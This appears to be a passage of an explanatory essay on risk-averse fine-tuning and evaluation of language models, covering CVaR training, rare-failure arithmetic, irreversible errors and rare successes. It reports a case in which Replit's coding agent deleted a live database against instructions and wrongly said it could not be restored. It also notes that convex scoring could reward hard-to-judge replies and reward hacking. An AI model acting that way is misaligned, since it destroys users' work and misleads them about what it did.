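These 2024 methods set a fixed threshold for a good or safe reply, while later work identifies the worst replies relative to the assistant's own scores. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) train on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score of the worst fraction α of replies. Like Peng and colleagues, they object to limits on the average because good scores can offset bad ones.

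Suppose an assistant scores 8 on nine replies in ten and 1 on the tenth. Its CVaR is 1 for α = 0.1, 4.5 for α = 0.2 and 7.3, the ordinary average, for α = 1. A second assistant that always scores 6 has a CVaR of 6 for every α, so it ranks higher than the first if α is below 0.35 and lower if α is above 0.35. A user who minds bad replies more would therefore choose a smaller α.

CVaR is closely related to the rectified penalty. For a score z, it equals the highest value that

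η − E[max(η − z, 0)]/α

can reach for any threshold η. With η fixed, this is the average of a concave utility function applied to each reply. In CVaR, η moves with the assistant's scores so that it always separates off the worst fraction. An assistant with a CVaR of 6 may therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on what a 6 means.

Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, to continue negative film reviews positively and toxic comments harmlessly. Early in training they used all the replies, because a model trained only on failures can't learn to produce good replies. They then gradually narrowed the batch to the worst replies. They report better scores across all prompts than with ordinary training, especially on the riskiest prompts.

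A better score for the worst replies doesn't always mean better replies. In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the prompt ends at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved" and goes on to praise the film. This raises the sentiment score from −2.99 for the prompt to 0.69, but the review now contradicts itself.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that lets the user set α at the time of use. They trained it at five values of α and tested it at values in between. The table gives results for their smallest model, Pythia-70M, and higher numbers are better. They set the adjustable model's α to match each test.

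| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film sentiment, worst 20% | Film sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

For harmlessness, training on the worst replies also gave the higher score on the broader test. For film reviews, it appears to have lowered the broader score from 0.89 to 0.79, but the standard deviations across five runs were about 0.25, so this may be chance. Describing the risk level in the prompt, without further training, raised the original model's harmlessness score on the worst 20% from −2.83 to 0.98, still far below the trained models' scores. Liu and colleagues checked the results with a separate language-model judge but acknowledge that human ratings are still missing.

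The two papers also differ in which replies count as the worst. Chaudhary and colleagues rank replies to many prompts together, while Liu and colleagues find the worst replies to each prompt and then average over prompts. Suppose an assistant always scores 8 on nine subjects and always scores 1 on the tenth, with equally many questions about each. The worst tenth of all its replies scores 1. But the replies to any one prompt all get the same score, so Liu and colleagues' method gives 7.3 for every α. A developer who wants to catch an assistant that is consistently wrong about one subject has to rank the replies together.

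Neither version handles very rare failures well unless α is tiny. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, harmful replies make up only 1% of the worst tenth, so the other 99% can still outweigh them in the average. With α = 0.001, the average would include only the harmful replies, but estimating it takes many thousands of replies.

### What a user encounters in 10,000 replies

A person who reads 28 replies a day receives over 10,000 in a year. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, that person will receive about ten harmful replies a year on average. If failures are independent, the chance of receiving none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. The table shows how the risk grows with use and what failure rate would leave a 95% chance of never receiving a harmful reply.

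| Replies received | Harmful replies expected at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of receiving none | Failure rate needed for a 95% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 1 in 1,950 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 1 in 19,500 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 1 in 195,000 |

A developer can easily miss such failures in testing. If 1 in 1,000 replies is harmful, a test of 1,000 replies still has a 37% chance of containing no harmful reply. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 195,000, a developer would need about 584,000 test replies with no failures.

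Real failures are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the assistant is unsafe only on a subject that 90% of users never ask about, and that the other 10% receive a harmful reply once in every 100. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, but nine users in ten receive no harmful replies, while the rest each receive about 100 in 10,000. The developer has to count failures per user to find this out.

The criteria treat this risk differently. Suppose one assistant gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 and its other replies are each worth 1 to the user, while a more cautious assistant's replies are always safe and worth 0.9. If a harmful reply is worth −L to the user, the per-reply criterion values the risky assistant at 0.999 − 0.001L, so it ranks that assistant higher if L is below 99. The ranking is the same for one reply as for 10,000, because the benefits and the expected harm both grow in proportion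 to use.

When utility applies to the average over many replies, rare harmful replies can have almost no effect on it. If ordinary replies score 10 for safety and harmful ones score 0, an assistant that gives one harmful reply in a thousand averages 9.99. Any utility function that increases with average safety would rank it above an assistant that scores 9.98 on every reply and never harms anyone.

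A user could instead limit the risk of very bad replies, for example by accepting at most a 5% chance of ever receiving a harmful one. The more replies the user reads, the lower the failure rate per reply then has to be, which runs counter to the argument that repetition makes the average the right measure.

Such a limit has a serious weakness: it counts one harmful reply the same as ten. Cutting the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 would spare this user eight harmful replies on average, but the chance of receiving none would rise only to about 14%. A developer who looked only at the limit would consider both assistants failures. For harms that a user can recover from, the per-reply criterion properly reflects the improvement, provided that L includes indirect effects such as the loss of trust after a confident error. A limit on the worst reply makes more sense when a user could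 not recover from a single error.

### Errors that can't be undone

An assistant that controls files and databases can make a very bad error. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, reported on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried a rollback and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

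If the rollback had failed, the damage would have gone beyond one bad action, because the later work depended on the data. Suppose again that one assistant's actions are worth 1 each and fail once in 1,000, but now a failure ends the project. Over a planned 10,000 actions, the expected total is only about 999, since the project will probably end long before it is finished. A cautious assistant whose actions are worth 0.9 each and never fail provides 9,000. The per-reply criterion gives the right answer only if the loss from a failure includes everything the user loses afterwards, which is far more at the start of a project than on the last day.

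Lemkin's case suggests that developers should reduce the damage from each failure as well as the failure rate. Lowering the rate to 1 in 195,000 is hard, and so is proving that it has been done. Keeping a backup outside the agent's reach is simpler, as in the earlier example of the photographs, but it doesn't help with some errors, such as letting a stranger read a confidential file.

### Rare successes

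Extreme replies can also be very good. Suppose a reply of quality x is worth u = x² to the user. One assistant scores 10 on one reply in ten and 1 on the rest, while another always scores 2.

| Criterion | One reply in ten at 10, the rest at 1 | Always 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-reply | (100 + 9 × 1)/10 = 10.9 | 4 |
| Average-level | 1.9² = 3.61 | 4 |

The per-reply criterion favours the erratic assistant by a wide margin, while the average-level criterion narrowly favours the steady one. With convex utility, the average-level criterion understates the value of rare successes, just as it understates the harm of rare failures when utility is concave. CVaR would be an even worse guide here, since for any α up to 0.9 it excludes the excellent replies and gives the erratic assistant a 1.

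Proofs are probably the clearest example of convex utility. A proof with one missing step may be worth little, while a complete one settles the question. Ten attempts that are each 90% complete are much better on average than one complete proof and nine half-finished attempts, but only the second set includes a proof. A user can also check a formal proof with a program, so rejecting the failed attempts takes little time.

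Searching for ideas is similar. A chemist who asks for ways to make a reaction cheaper can ignore nine useless suggestions if the tenth saves a year of work. The same goes for a company that needs a name, or for a programmer who is looking for the cause of an obscure bug and can test each suggestion in a minute.

In all these cases the user can easily recognise a success and discard a failure. If checking each poor reply takes away c points, the erratic assistant averages 10.9 − 0.9c points per reply, and it beats the steady one only if c is below about 7.7. Medical advice rarely meets this condition. A patient who gets one brilliant diagnosis and nine wrong ones usually can't tell them apart and may act on the wrong ones.

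Many everyday tasks leave no room for an exceptionally good reply. Once a train time is correct or a reminder arrives on time, further quality adds almost nothing, so utility is concave and an erratic assistant can't make up for its failures with rare successes. Translations of routine letters and summaries of meetings are similar.

Even in the search for ideas, later excellent replies aren't always worth as much as the first. The calculation above counts each one at its full 100 points, which is right if each solves a different problem. If all the replies address the same problem, the user mainly needs one excellent reply, as when choosing the best of several drafts. The erratic assistant has a 65% chance of producing at least one in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22, so further attempts add little.

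Training a model on convex utility is also risky because squaring a score rewards errors in the score. If the measured quality of a reply includes random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, the error adds an average of 9 points to the squared score, more than the 4 points that a reply of quality 2 should get. A model could therefore gain by writing replies that are hard to judge, and squaring would give even more weight to the high scores that Wang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Developers should use convex utility in training mainly where they can verify success, as with a proof or a program that has to pass tests.

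Harm and quality are separate attributes, so the same user can want protection from rare failures and still hope for rare successes. For a novelist who asks for plot ideas, a developer could square the score for originality and subtract a penalty of λ max(C, 0) for harm. A dull idea then hardly matters to the novelist, but a brilliant one can't make up for a reply that deletes the manuscript.
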